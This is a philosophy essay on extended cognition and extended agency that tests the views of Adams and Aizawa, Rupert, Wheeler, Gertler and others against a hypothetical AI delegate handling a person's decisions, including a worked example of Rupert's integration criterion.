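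Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, defends the distinction between coupling and constitution by returning to the thermostat. When the metal strip warms up, it expands and the room does not. He says that if Ross and Ladyman's rules for translating claims into physics can't express that, the rules need checking. This is a good answer about metal, because everyone knows how to tell whether metal has expanded. Nobody has an equally good way to tell whether something is thinking, so the answer works for minds only if Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive, or a better one, works.

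### What AI has done to the evidence

Adams and Aizawa supported that mark partly with evidence about machines, which have since changed. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", they considered whether brains and tools might process information on the same principles. They said that the consumer electronics of the time, including DVD players, personal computers, mobile phones and digital cameras, all processed information differently from the brain. They said this difference was why brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions while the devices could not, and why people needed brains to drive cars.

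None of the three examples still holds. Language models now converse and draft letters, phones recognise their owners' faces in poor light, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. Ines's correspondents may not be able to tell which of her letters the delegate drafted.

Adams and Aizawa had inferred a difference in how the devices worked from a difference in what they could do. They can no longer make that inference, but it does not follow that a language model works as a brain does. In their 2001 paper, they warn against inferring similar workings from similar behaviour. A program could hold a sensible conversation by finding every reply in a gigantic stored list, but it would not be conversing in the way people do. The best chess programs of the time considered millions or billions of moves, whereas eye-movement studies suggested that grandmasters considered very few.

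Language models do not use a stored list of conversations, but compose sentences that nobody has written before. The example of the list therefore shows that good conversation does not prove thinking, but leaves open whether a language model's way of producing it is thinking. Adams and Aizawa would have to point to differences between that process and human thinking, and there are many. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of computing for an easy word as for a hard one, though it can spend longer on a difficult question by writing out intermediate steps. It has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Ines's delegate can also retrieve a note word for word after several years, which people can rarely do from memory.

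How much such differences matter depends on how varied cognitive processes can be. Piredda accuses Adams and Aizawa, much as Wheeler accused Rupert, of treating typical features of human cognition, such as a short-term memory limited to five to seven letters, as requirements for all cognition. Adams and Aizawa say that such findings should guide psychologists in working out what memory is, not that all cognition must have that limit. But they give no rule for telling which differences matter. They need one to compare brains with language models, though they hardly needed one for a Rolodex or a DVD player.

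AI also weakens Adams and Aizawa's argument that tools have too little in common for any science to cover people together with their tools. Ines now uses one language model for work that once took a diary, an address book and a travel agent, and psychologists might well find regularities in how people behave with such models. Adams and Aizawa suggested a reply in their 2001 paper, where they wrote that people using digital computers would have essentially the capacities of the computers, so a theory of the two together might reduce to a theory of computing. For the 150 decisions, a science of Ines and her delegate could similarly be mostly a science of the delegate.

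### Do the delegate's states mean anything by themselves?

The condition about content has held up better because it never depended on what machines could do. Adams and Aizawa applied it to artificial intelligence in 2001. They imagined that scientists had discovered the program of the human mind and were running it on an electronic computer, which multiplied 347 by 957 through exactly the same steps as a particular person. They said that even this machine would lack cognition unless its states met the conditions for non-derived content, but they did not say that no computer could meet those conditions.

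Whether language models meet them is now a matter of dispute. Much depends on where non-derived content comes from, which Adams and Aizawa leave open. They mention several theories, and these point in different directions when applied to a language model:

- For Fred Dretske, a state means something if its function in a system is to indicate that thing. Training might give a model's internal states functions of this sort.
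- Ruth Millikan explains content by a history of selection. Training strengthens whatever improves a model's performance, which is at least similar to selection.
- On Jerry Fodor's theory, roughly, a symbol means horses if horses cause it by a law of nature, and other things cause it only because horses do. A model that has learned only from text has never encountered a horse, so its link to horses runs through what people have written.
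- John Searle regards content as a causal property of things like brains. A computer would not get it merely by running the right program.

Adams and Aizawa's argument about access gives some support to the view that models have content that does not depend on convention. No engineer decided which pattern of activity in the network would stand for early flights. Training produced the pattern, and researchers have to investigate to find out what it stands for. If meaning by convention requires people to pick out a thing and agree on what it will mean, the patterns inside a model do not get their meaning by convention.

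A model learns from human writing, which has only derived meaning, but Adams and Aizawa could not consistently conclude from this alone that the model's states have merely derived content. They considered an argument of the same form on Clark's behalf, about the overlapping circles, and rejected it. They said that a thought may owe its existence to a convention without owing its meaning to one.

A better sceptical objection is that a state without conventional meaning may have no meaning at all. Training rewards a model for predicting text and for giving answers that people prefer. Its states might therefore track only which words usually follow which, not flights or mornings. Defenders can reply that a model has to track facts about flights to predict what people write about them. Dretske's theory does not easily settle this, because the words and the facts vary together so closely in the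 training text that it is hard to say which a state has the function of indicating.

A delegate also has parts of different kinds. Its note that Ines hates early flights is a line of English in a file, and its meaning is derived, like that of an entry in Otto's notebook. If anything in the delegate has non-derived content, it is the activity of the language model that reads the note. Functionalists have a better case for calling the note one of Ines's preferences than they do for any other part of the delegate, but the note does not meet Adams and Aizawa's conditions for being cognitive. The model has a better chance of meeting them, but it may do the same work for many other people.

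### Whose thinking it would be

If the model does think, the pencil joke no longer applies. Being coupled to Ines would not explain why the delegate thought she was free on Thursday, because the delegate would be a thinker whoever it worked for. But the charge of fallacy would remain. Two people who spend an afternoon working on a problem together are closely coupled and both think, but that is not enough to make one person's thoughts belong to the other.

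If the delegate's processing is cognitive, the mark of the cognitive cannot settle whether it is part of Ines's cognition. The mark seemed sufficient for pencils and notebooks, because a process that is not cognitive cannot be part of her cognition. Finding that the delegate's processing is cognitive would remove that reason for denying that it is hers, but would not show that it is. Clark had already recognized this when he said that a suitable part might belong to one system, to another or to none.

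Coupling, his own proposal for filling it, also fails to show by itself which of the two is part of the other, because coupling is mutual. The trust-and-glue conditions do have a direction, because one party consults and endorses what the other supplies. When Ines asks about Thursday, she consults the delegate. In the 150 decisions, the delegate consults what it has stored about her and acts on it without checking. If the delegate has a mind, the conditions seem to make her recorded preferences part of that mind at least as clearly as they make the delegate part of hers.

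In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, but they think the accusation hides an important question about when cognition is spread across a coupled system. Instead of tight coupling, they require that the system as a whole take responsibility for what it does with meanings. A letter that Ines has revised and approved seems to qualify, because if the client finds a mistake in it, she will correct it as her own. But suppose the delegate wrongly tells a conference organiser that Ines will be abroad that week. She may apologise when she finds out, but an employer might do the same for an assistant, so her apology would not settle whether she had said it herself.

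## Rupert's view that minds depend on tools without including them

Someone who thinks the delegate is outside Ines's mind can simply say that she relied on it to answer her mail and it gave a wrong answer about the conference. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives a general argument for describing people and their tools this way. He thinks embedded cognition explains whatever extended cognition explains and requires fewer changes to what scientists believe about minds.

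Rupert does not use Adams and Aizawa's condition about non-derived content. He says that calling the writing in a notebook "derived" without first working through the theories of content would assume the answer. His argument would therefore still hold if language models turned out to have non-derived content.

### The same facts at less cost

Defenders of embedded cognition say that thinking depends on outside things in ways psychologists had not expected, which is a stronger claim than the truism that people use tools. Rupert describes a man who wants to speak to his best friend when she is the only other living thing in the room. He could keep a detailed mental picture of the whole room and search it for something that matches his memory of her, but looking for signs of life takes much less work. A psychologist who ignored the room would credit the man's brain with calculations it never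 makes, but this doesn't imply that the room is part of his mind.

Some defenders of extended cognition move from the embedded claim to the extended one with little argument. Daniel Dennett observed that some old people manage well at home but not in an institution, because their homes have landmarks and reminders that keep their habits going. He then said that taking them away from home separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert finds the explanation sensible, but it works equally well if the reminders are outside the mind. Needing to know about one thing to understand another also doesn't make the first part of the second. A historian has to study the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland fully, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

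In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) argues against extended cognition on grounds of simplicity. Psychologists find stable patterns in how people behave, for instance in how they follow stories, even when the materials around them change. The best explanation is that at least one stable cognitive system exists inside the skin. Defenders of extended cognition also need that inner system, the tool and the interaction between them, but they add that all of these together make up a further cognitive system. If the inner system and its interaction with the tool already explain what the person does, the further system explains nothing more.

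Ines tells the delegate about her tastes, and it stores what she says and acts on it. That is enough to explain why she has a free evening on Thursday. Adding that she and the delegate are one mind does not help predict what either of them will do next.

Clark and Chalmers thought that mentioning Otto's use of his notebook added a needless step to the explanation of his walk to the museum. Rupert replies that the extra step is informative. If Otto writes down a list and another person memorises it, they will perform differently on a test, and explaining the difference requires mentioning that Otto looks things up. The extra step is at least as informative with a delegate. If a client never receives a reply, Ines will want to know whether she failed to give an instruction or the delegate failed to follow it.

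The argument relies on the record of cognitive science, which has mostly studied people without their tools. Reviewing Rupert's 2009 book *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, Sneddon objects that successful explanations involving tools might change what scientists count as cognitive. Rupert accepts in his 2004 article that future research should decide the matter, so his argument is about which view to prefer for now.

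### Two experiments on memory

Clark and Chalmers said that a wider notion of belief that covers Otto would be more useful in explanation. Rupert tests this claim on memory, which psychologists have studied in detail, and relies especially on two findings.

Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes it harder to learn something new. In a typical experiment, people memorise a list of married couples, so that on hearing "John" they can answer "Sally". The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and John is now with Mary. Because the old answers interfere, people learn the new pairs significantly more slowly than they learned the old ones, or than they would learn a list of entirely new names.

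Someone with a notepad would not have this trouble. She writes down the first list, then the second, and reads the answers from whichever list she needs. She also has no learning curve, since she gets every pair right the first time.

The other finding is the generation effect, which Wheeler's imagined patient lacks. In a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, one group of people read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and another group made up their own. The second group did significantly better when they later heard the first word of a pair and had to supply the other. Rupert expects no such advantage among people who can look up the pairs in a notebook. He did not test this prediction, but it is hard to doubt.

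Rupert anticipates the reply that negative transfer is a malfunction, and that a tool need not share the defects of memory. That reply does not apply to the generation effect, which is one of the ways memory works well. He also accepts that someone might design an external store that showed both effects. But people cannot avoid these effects when they rely on their own memory, whereas with a notebook they are optional and hard to produce.

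The contrast also applies to the delegate. If Ines changes dentists, she may still set off for the old surgery months later. The delegate can replace one address with the other and never make that mistake. If it kept both addresses and picked the wrong one, the error would look like negative transfer, but deleting the old address would fix it.

### A definition wide enough for a notebook

A defender can grant these differences and define memory more broadly, perhaps as any access to stored information, so that Otto's notebook and the delegate's file on Ines both count. Rupert doubts that so broad a definition explains anything. He imagines a man who lives in a library and who, in this sense, knows everything in its books. Saying that he knows all this does little to explain why he can answer questions that other people cannot, since most people can find the answer to a difficult question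 given enough time and motivation. Whether they succeed depends largely on how they can get at the information and how they search for it, and the broad definition leaves out both.

Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, points out that the library is an early example of cognitive bloat. Another of his examples from 2004 is directory enquiries. Otto can always reach the operator, gets an answer easily and believes whatever number he hears, so by the three trust-and-glue conditions he would already have a true belief about the telephone number of every person listed. A delegate that can search the internet makes the problem worse, because Ines would have beliefs about the opening hours of every shop in the country.

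Clark and Chalmers could avoid this by insisting on their fourth feature, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past. This would exclude most of the numbers in the directory, because Otto has never thought about them. But Rupert takes conscious endorsement to happen inside the organism, so the requirement gives internal processes a special authority that defenders of extended cognition meant to deny them. A defender can consistently accept this, but it then becomes more natural to say that Otto's mind is inside him and uses the directory.

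Rupert also considers replacing endorsement with a requirement that the person caused the record to exist. This doesn't help much, because someone can create an enormous database by pressing a key. Ines does something similar when she lets the delegate read ten years of her mail and make notes on it.

### Wheeler's answer

Defenders of extended cognition must therefore choose between two definitions of memory. A definition based on the details that psychologists study excludes notebooks, while one loose enough to include them has little scientific use. Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, calls this the Rupert Dilemma and tries to show that a defender can safely choose either definition.

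Wheeler had already used his imagined patient to defend the loose definition. Rupert replies that a word can be useful to scientists without naming a real kind of thing. "Bell Labs research" is a convenient label for everything one company's laboratories produced, and nobody expects all of it to have a common nature. According to Wheeler, Rupert's test is that two things belong to the same broad kind if scientists can adjust or extend a model of one to fit the other. If a Martian behaved as if it remembered things, but no adjustment or extension of the models of human memory explained how it did so, Rupert would deny that it had memory in the scientific sense.

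Wheeler's newer answer concerns reasoning with symbols. William Bechtel has suggested that people do logic and mathematics by combining a pattern-recognising network in the brain with written symbols that follow strict rules. Wheeler adds an idea from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who held that a physical symbol system, a material system that combines symbols according to their structure, has what it needs for intelligent action. If this is true even of a few abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, then the brain and the page together could be such a system. Psychologists already study its details, and the systems for logic, mathematics and language have enough in common to pass Rupert's test.

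This reply is better than the patient example because it names a specific mechanism. But Wheeler acknowledges that Bechtel himself places the cognitive part of that mechanism inside the skin. Rupert could also accept every detail and still say that the brain uses the page as a tool. Wheeler also has to assume that Newell and Simon were right about some human abilities. His account fits Ines's work on a draft better than it fits the 150 decisions in which the delegate handles all the symbols itself.

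The two philosophers' views on cognitive bloat are closer than they appear. Wheeler excludes Sprevak's unused Mayan calendar program from the mind, whether it is in a Martian's head or on a desktop computer, because it is not integrated with the rest of what the Martian or the computer's owner thinks and knows. He notes that brains contain things that do no thinking, such as the glial cells that hold neurons in place and supply them with nutrients. But he does not give a measure of integration, so we cannot tell how much of a delegate is integrated with its principal.

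Rupert needs such a measure as well, partly because he changed his mind about memory. In 2004, he argued that the various memory systems inside the head had much in common, since similar mathematical curves describe learning and forgetting in many experiments. In 2013, he wrote that these systems probably differed from one another at least as much as they differed from systems unrelated to memory. If they are that different and still belong to one mind, something other than similarity must make them part of that mind. The differences between a notebook and memory inside the head would then not be enough to exclude the notebook. Rupert says he never intended the comparison with memory as a direct attack on extended cognition, only as a reply to one argument for it.

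### Mechanisms that work together

Rupert's own proposal, made in his 2009 book and refined ten years later, is that a cognitive system is a persisting set of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping combinations, to many forms of intelligent behaviour. Each mechanism has a particular job, such as detecting edges in what a person sees. Rupert thinks people are intelligent because they are flexible, and flexible because the same mechanisms can combine in different ways for different tasks.

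Rupert measures this with conditional probabilities, the probability of one thing given another. He has been to two concerts by the band Yes, and the singer Jon Anderson performed at both, so going by his own history, the probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1. It is that high even though both events are rare in his life.

His criterion has seven steps:

1. For one subject at one time, take the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any form of intelligent behaviour, and form every possible set of two or more of them.
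2. Divide each set into two groups in every possible way. For each form of intelligent behaviour, find the probability that all of one group contributes, given that all of the other group does, and do the same in reverse.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the higher ones and the lower ones.
5. Count how many times each mechanism appears in the sets above that gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
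6. Find the statistically significant gap between the mechanisms that appear often and those that do not.
7. The cognitive system consists of all the mechanisms above this second gap, and nothing else.

The list of probabilities grows quickly as mechanisms are added. Rupert works through four mechanisms that help a person avoid obstacles, three of them visual and one that controls movement. The six pairs give 12 probabilities, the four sets of three give 24, and the one set of four gives 14, for a total of 50. By the same arithmetic, ten mechanisms would give 57,002 for a single form of behaviour. He offers the steps as a description of what integration is, and does not expect anyone to carry them out in full.

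The word "distinctive" in the first step excludes oxygen, which contributes to everything the body does, intelligent or not. The criterion does not mention the skull or the skin. The mechanisms have to contribute to the same behaviour, but they don't have to affect one another, so two mechanisms could belong to one mind without being coupled. Rupert therefore doesn't infer parthood from coupling, the inference that Adams and Aizawa call a fallacy.

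Most tools do badly at the fifth step because they serve one purpose. A slide rule may appear in many sets for arithmetic but in none for conversation or finding the way home. Rupert leaves open whether something like an iPhone could be part of a person's cognitive system if it helped with many kinds of task alongside a changing mix of other mechanisms. In the same paper, he mentions the common complaint that an AI system does only one thing, such as playing chess or driving a car. That complaint does not fit the language model behind Ines's delegate, which drafts letters, compares flights and plans holidays.

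### The criterion applied to Ines's week

Ines's 200 decisions can illustrate the calculation. The figures are invented and simplified. They combine forms of behaviour that Rupert would treat separately, such as shopping and correspondence, and count her deliberation as one mechanism, although it must involve many.

The delegate takes 150 of the 200 decisions alone and drafts another 40, so it contributes to 190, or 0.95. Ines's deliberation contributes to 50, or 0.25, made up of the 40 drafts and the 10 decisions she keeps for herself. The delegate contributes to 40 of those 50, or 0.80, which is lower than its overall share of 0.95. The delegate's contribution and Ines's deliberation therefore tend to replace each other.

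Her own memory follows a different pattern. Suppose it contributes to 48 of the 50 decisions she deliberates about and to none of the others. Its share is only 0.24 across all her decisions but 0.96 across those she deliberates about, so her memory and her deliberation nearly always work together.

In his seven steps, Rupert ranks the conditional probabilities themselves and does not compare them with overall shares, and 0.80 is fairly high. In the other direction, Ines's deliberation contributes to 40 of the delegate's 190 decisions, or 0.21, but a low figure in one direction does not exclude a mechanism. Executive control, which keeps people focused on what they are doing, is usually at work whenever some other mechanism is, but any one of those other mechanisms is often idle while executive control is at work. Rupert expects executive control to qualify easily, and a defender could say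 that the delegate resembles it. The comparison with overall shares is still a useful check, because anything that contributes to 95 per cent of decisions will have a high probability given almost anything else.

A more basic objection is that the calculation starts from the behaviour of a particular subject. To count the 150 solo decisions as Ines's behaviour is to assume that her system produced them, and whether it did is exactly what is in dispute. Leaving them out changes several of the figures:

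| | All 200 decisions | Only the 50 Ines deliberates about |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate's overall share | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Delegate, given her deliberation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Her deliberation, given the delegate | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Her memory's overall share | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Her memory, given her deliberation | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Her deliberation, given her memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the 150 decisions, there is no longer any sign that the delegate and Ines's deliberation replace each other, but only because she deliberates about all 50 remaining decisions. That leaves none made without deliberation to compare them with. The rise in her memory's share disappears for the same reason.

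The delegate now does better on Rupert's own ranking, rising from 0.21 to 1.00, but the improvement comes entirely from drafts that Ines considers herself. If a defender used this improvement to include the delegate in her cognitive system, and then counted the 150 as that system's work, the lower figures would return. The seven steps do not specify which decisions to count. A human secretary who handled the same decisions would have the same figures.

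A stronger reason for Rupert to exclude the delegate for now is that these decisions are a small part of what Ines does intelligently. In the same week, she recognises her neighbours, crosses busy roads, cooks, follows the plot of a film and argues with her brother. Her memory and perception contribute to nearly all of this, in constantly changing combinations, while the delegate contributes very little. If she began to consult it through an earpiece all day, the difference would shrink.

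### When the provider retires the model

Rupert also requires the parts of a cognitive system to last. In his 2009 book, he argued that psychologists have succeeded by studying systems that persist, and that a person and the tool they are using usually form a system that is too short-lived. Wilson, in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, another review of the book, replies that cognitive systems may last for different lengths of time. He and Clark distinguish extended systems that form once, those that form repeatedly and those that are nearly permanent. Wilson says that assuming extended systems seldom last long enough amounts to assuming the conclusion.

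Delegates in 2026 are an awkward case for both sides. Ines may use hers every day for years, which is long enough by most standards. But the companies that run language models retire, replace and sometimes suspend them. Ines has no say in this, so the component that weighs her invitations can disappear overnight.

Replacement alone would not exclude the delegate, because brains change too. As people age, some tasks that once relied on areas towards the back of the brain come to rely more on areas towards the front. Rupert says that a person's cognitive system can gain and lose members in this way, and he shows how a loss would affect his measure. Suppose that one mechanism always works with twelve others on some task. If we count only pairs, it appears in 24 high conditional probabilities, two for each of the others. If it then falls out of use while the others carry on, the probability that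 it contributes, given that any one of them does, falls towards zero. The probability that each of them contributes, given that it does, may stay high because they contributed whenever it did in the past, in which case it still appears in 12.

Rupert amended the criterion to include what mechanisms would do in realistic situations that have not arisen, so that past contributions alone do not keep a mechanism in the system. An idle mechanism that is still ready to work stays in the system, and one that can no longer work drops from 24 appearances to none. A retired model therefore leaves Ines's system at once, if it was ever part of it. Its successor might qualify almost immediately, before making many decisions, because it would handle her invitations if any arrived. A suspended model is harder to classify. It would contribute if the provider switched it back on, but whether that counts as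 a realistic situation depends on why the provider suspended it.

Suppose the provider transfers everything the delegate has stored about Ines to the new model. Rupert discussed a similar case in 2004, in which a child learns to walk on one floor and later walks on others. He objected to the idea that a single system of person and floor persists as the floors change, because a description general enough to cover every floor leaves out how the child learned on a particular one. Similarly, "whatever model reads Ines's notes" describes both the old model and the new one, but it does not explain why either declined an invitation.

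Whether the delegate persists depends largely on how the new model uses the notes it inherits. The old model weighed the note that Ines hates early flights against the price. If the new one treats the same note as a strict rule and books her an afternoon flight at three times the price, her preference has been lost even though the wording is unchanged, at least as a functionalist understands preferences. If it handles her notes almost exactly as the old one did, the change is more like that in an ageing brain, where different mechanisms take over the same work. Rupert would then have little reason to exclude the delegate for lack of persistence, though he could still say that it contributes to too few kinds of behaviour.

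It is also unclear which particular part of the delegate would persist. Rupert excludes light from the cognitive system, although vision depends on it, because no single photon contributes more than once. Providers typically run many copies of a model on many machines, and Ines's requests may go to a different copy each time. Her stored notes are a better candidate, since the same notes contribute repeatedly and concern only her. But notes cannot decline an invitation, so if they are the only part of the delegate that lasts, Ines still depends on something outside her system to make the 150 decisions.

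## The view that the mind extends but the agent does not

Even if Rupert is wrong and the delegate's notes about Ines are part of her mind, she might not be the one acting when the delegate declines an invitation. Some philosophers accept that memory or thinking can extend into a tool, or leave the matter open, but deny that the agent extends with it. Gertler, more unusually, accepts most of what Clark and Chalmers say about Otto and concludes that the mind includes less than most philosophers believe.

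### A robot that acts on Otto's notebook

Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, agrees that the entries in Otto's notebook play much the same role as memories in a brain. Clark and Chalmers assume that stored memories are part of the mind, and infer that the notebook is too. Gertler rejects this assumption and holds that a mind consists only of occurrent states, the thoughts, wishes and experiences that a person is having at the time. On this view, neither Inga's stored belief about the museum nor Otto's notebook is part of its owner's mind. Gertler presents this view as the best alternative for people who doubt that minds extend, and does not claim to have conclusively refuted Clark and Chalmers.

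In *The Narrow Mind*, an undated draft that reaches the same conclusion, Gertler argues that stored information affects what Otto does only through his conscious thoughts. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he has read the entry in his notebook and now thinks the museum is there. Twin Otto's notebook has the museum on 51st Street, but if he misread his handwriting as "53rd", he would have the same conscious thought as Otto and walk to 53rd Street too.

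Clark and Chalmers could answer that stored beliefs sometimes cause behaviour directly, without conscious thought. In response, Gertler imagines that Otto programs a robot with the information from his notebook, so that it can accompany him to the museum and remind him where he is going. By Clark and Chalmers's standards, the robot contains some of Otto's beliefs. If stored beliefs can cause behaviour directly, then whatever the robot does because of that information seems to be Otto's own behaviour, a conclusion Gertler finds unacceptable.

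One reply is that Otto's behaviour must involve his body. Gertler thinks this conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's claim that nothing about skull and skin is sacred. The rule would also have to allow for artificial limbs while excluding the robot, and she thinks that requiring some contribution from his nervous system would be an arbitrary way to do this. Even then, the rule would count too much as his behaviour. Suppose the information Otto once gave the robot leads it to hit his knee, and his leg shoots out. The rule would count the kick as something he did, because his body moved as a result of his stored beliefs and desires.

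The knee example is a smaller problem than it looks, because anyone who explains actions by beliefs and desires already has to exclude cases in which these cause a movement in the wrong way, even when they are in the head. A speaker may want so badly to make her audience laugh that she trips from nerves, and they laugh. Her desire caused the fall, but she did not fall on purpose. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains, and a rule that dealt with the speaker's fall might also deal with the knee example.

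The robot itself is harder to explain away, and Ines's delegate closely resembles it. But the delegate is also a problem for Gertler. Suppose that while Ines is asleep, someone deletes the note saying she hates early flights. The delegate then keeps a 6 a.m. booking that it would otherwise have cancelled, although her conscious thoughts are the same either way. Gertler therefore can't say that the note makes a difference only through Ines's thoughts. She would have to say that the cancellation is not Ines's behaviour, and a defender who is willing to call the robot's movements Otto's behaviour will deny that.

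Gertler's own view also has a problem. It excludes the delegate's 150 solo decisions from Ines's agency only by excluding much that most people would call hers. Clark and Chalmers objected that a self made only of passing thoughts would lack psychological continuity. Gertler replies that the cars from one factory belong together because of where they came from, although the factory is not a car. In the same way, a lasting organism could connect a person's thoughts without being one of them. That may explain continuity, but Ines's love for her brother would still be outside her mind whenever she was thinking about something else.

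### Otto and Otto+

In *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, Harris (2019) makes a less drastic proposal, which keeps stored beliefs in the mind but attributes them to a larger agent. On this view, the belief in the notebook belongs to Otto+, which consists of Otto and the notebook. Otto himself has no belief about the museum's address until he looks it up.

Harris compares this with a reply to John Searle, who imagined himself producing good answers in Chinese by following English instructions for handling symbols he could not read. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understood Chinese. The reply is that the whole system of Searle, symbols and instructions understands it, even though Searle does not. Functionalists who accept that reply have a reason to say that the system of Otto and his notebook has the belief, even though Otto does not. This view also deals with cognitive bloat,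 since a man who carries a telephone directory does not acquire thousands of beliefs, though the larger system might, just as a group can know more than any of its members.

Clark and Chalmers could respond that Otto is the larger system, which is how they describe him. Harris disagrees, partly because of Aizawa's example of Otis, a chemistry student who copies his textbook onto cards instead of studying and consults them during the exam. Otis does not know much chemistry, however long he has cheated this way, but he would if he were the system of student and cards. Harris also cites Edwin Hutchins's study of a ship's navigation team. Hutchins attributes the team's thinking to the team, and nobody supposes that one sailor has grown to include the others. Finally, Harris points out that the notebook compensates for Otto's poor memory but does not cure his Alzheimer's disease.

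The point about Alzheimer's is weak. An artificial leg does not restore the lost leg, but its wearer still does the walking, and nobody attributes it to a larger agent that includes her. The ship is a better comparison for a delegate than for a notebook. A sailor's colleagues cannot easily become part of her because each is already an agent. A notebook is not an agent, and a delegate may or may not be one, depending on whether it has goals of its own.

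In another objection, Miljana Milojevic argues that Otto+ is the same person as the earlier Otto because the two are psychologically continuous, meaning that overlapping chains of memory and character connect them. Harris replies that the biological Otto is also continuous with the earlier Otto. The continuity therefore branches, and on the theory of personal identity that Milojevic uses, branching continuity does not preserve identity. But the continuity branches only if Otto and Otto+ are two agents, which Milojevic denies.

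If Harris is right, one could say that Ines+ turned down the conference. This avoids choosing between Ines and the delegate, but it doesn't make the refusal hers. A committee can reject a proposal while one of its members is on holiday, and her membership doesn't mean she rejected it. Ines+ is also awkward to deal with, because if the refusal was a mistake, the organiser will expect Ines to put it right.

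### Does acting require consciousness?

Some philosophers restrict agency to the human being for a different reason. They begin with autonomous action, in which a person acts on her own decisions. On this view, she must be able to consider her reasons, reject them, and notice if someone has tampered with them, and she must also experience herself as the source of what she does. Tim Bayne has suggested that this experience may be necessary for forming and keeping track of plans, and that it may give people knowledge of their own actions, so that they can ask whether they are acting sensibly.

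The argument also depends on the claim that such experience cannot extend into a tool, and Chalmers gives a reason to accept it. He ties consciousness to information that is directly available for controlling behaviour as a whole. Information in a notebook has to travel from the page to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control behaviour, while information already in the brain has to cover only some of the last stage. Chalmers therefore thinks that a notebook can hold a belief but not a conscious experience. If autonomous agency requires conscious experience, it seems to belong to Otto alone, even if his memory is partly in the notebook.

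This conclusion does not follow from the argument, which shows that an autonomous agent must have a conscious part but not that every part must be conscious. Ines's legs have no experiences, yet they are part of the woman who walks to work. Clark's answer about non-derived content relied on the same distinction between a whole and its parts. A system of Ines and her delegate could likewise be conscious because Ines is.

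Still, a part's consciousness can make the system's actions autonomous only if it contributes to those actions. When Ines revises a letter to a client, her awareness of what she wants to say affects what the client receives. But her consciousness contributes nothing when the delegate moves her dental appointment overnight. The argument is therefore more convincing about particular decisions than about which objects can be part of an agent.

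Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend extended agency on moral grounds. They argue that if a deeply integrated device is part of a person, it no longer threatens her autonomy from outside, and the law should protect it as it protects her body. They also think it would be unjust to hold her fully responsible for failing at a task after someone had taken away the device she always used for it. These may be good reasons to protect the device, but they do not show that its decisions are hers. Farina and Lavazza themselves require her to consciously adopt the device first, and she must make that decision before it is part of her.

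### The taxi driver and her app

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, distinguish the boundaries of thinking from those of agency. Whether a tool is part of someone's thinking depends on how the thinking works, but whether it is part of the agent is a question for the theory of action and depends on whether the person is in control or something is manipulating her. The two questions are related because acting depends on thinking. But however the dispute about extended cognition is resolved, a person's agency may depend on a tool, and this dependence does not make the tool part of the agent.

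Telakivi and colleagues discuss AI extenders, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term for AI tools that work as non-autonomous parts of their users' cognition. One example is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on. She is familiar with the app rather than the street signs, and she follows its instructions without question when all seems well. She navigates the city very competently with the app but could barely do so without it. They use the example to show how closely a person and an AI tool can fit together, and how a skill can deteriorate.

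A variation on the example shows why control matters separately. Suppose that the app is part of the driver's navigating. She is driving because she steers, watches the road and can ignore an instruction that would take her into a closed street. If she sat in the back of a driverless taxi that used the same app, she could follow the same map and think about each turn exactly as before, but she would no longer be driving. Ines's 40 drafts are like the first journey, because nothing goes out until she has considered it. In the 150 decisions she is like the taxi passenger, who chose the destination but may not be following the route.

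Telakivi and colleagues hold that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation. They imagine people whose devices help or hinder these abilities. One of them, Riku, cannot recognise other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions lets him take them into account, and so makes him responsible for his behaviour in situations where he was not before.

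Reko, the user most like Ines, has an assistant that schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. At first it helps, but later he feels that he is no longer in charge and that his choices come from the device. It seems natural to include Riku's helmet in the agent, but in Reko's case it seems more natural to say that the technology is preventing him from exercising his agency. Telakivi and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, then the agent includes whatever provides those capacities but not what suppresses them.

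On this approach, a device could stop being part of someone just because she began to defer to it more, even if it worked the same way as before. This is less odd than it sounds, because people already talk this way about what goes on inside the head. An addict may say that it is not really she who wants the drug, even though the craving is in her brain. Calling something "part of the agent" is, on this approach, partly a judgment about control. Ines would therefore have to find out whether she controlled the delegate before she could call it part of her as an agent, and she could not use its being part of her as evidence that she controlled it.

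### What people do without thinking

The best reply to all these views is that much of what people do is neither conscious nor deliberate. Ines locks her front door every morning and often can't remember doing it. She types "kind regards" without deciding to. We still say that she locked the door and typed the words. Harris observes that ordinary beliefs also regularly form through unconscious processes, so requiring conscious endorsement of every extended belief seems too strict. A defender can say the same about action. If Ines can lock a door without thinking about it, perhaps she can also decline an invitation through her delegate without thinking about it.

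This is a serious difficulty for anyone who requires conscious thought behind every action. Gertler could say that Ines was briefly aware of the key in her hand. But that awareness need not have included the belief that explains her action, such as the belief that an unlocked house is easy to burgle.

How much the reply supports the delegate depends on the decision. Suppose Ines used to make 100 of the 150 repeat choices by habit, and the other 50 require someone to weigh one thing against another. Buying coffee is one of the 100. For years she took the same packet from the shelf without thinking, and now the delegate orders it. The delegate might keep ordering coffee after her doctor told her to give it up, but she might also have kept buying it out of habit.

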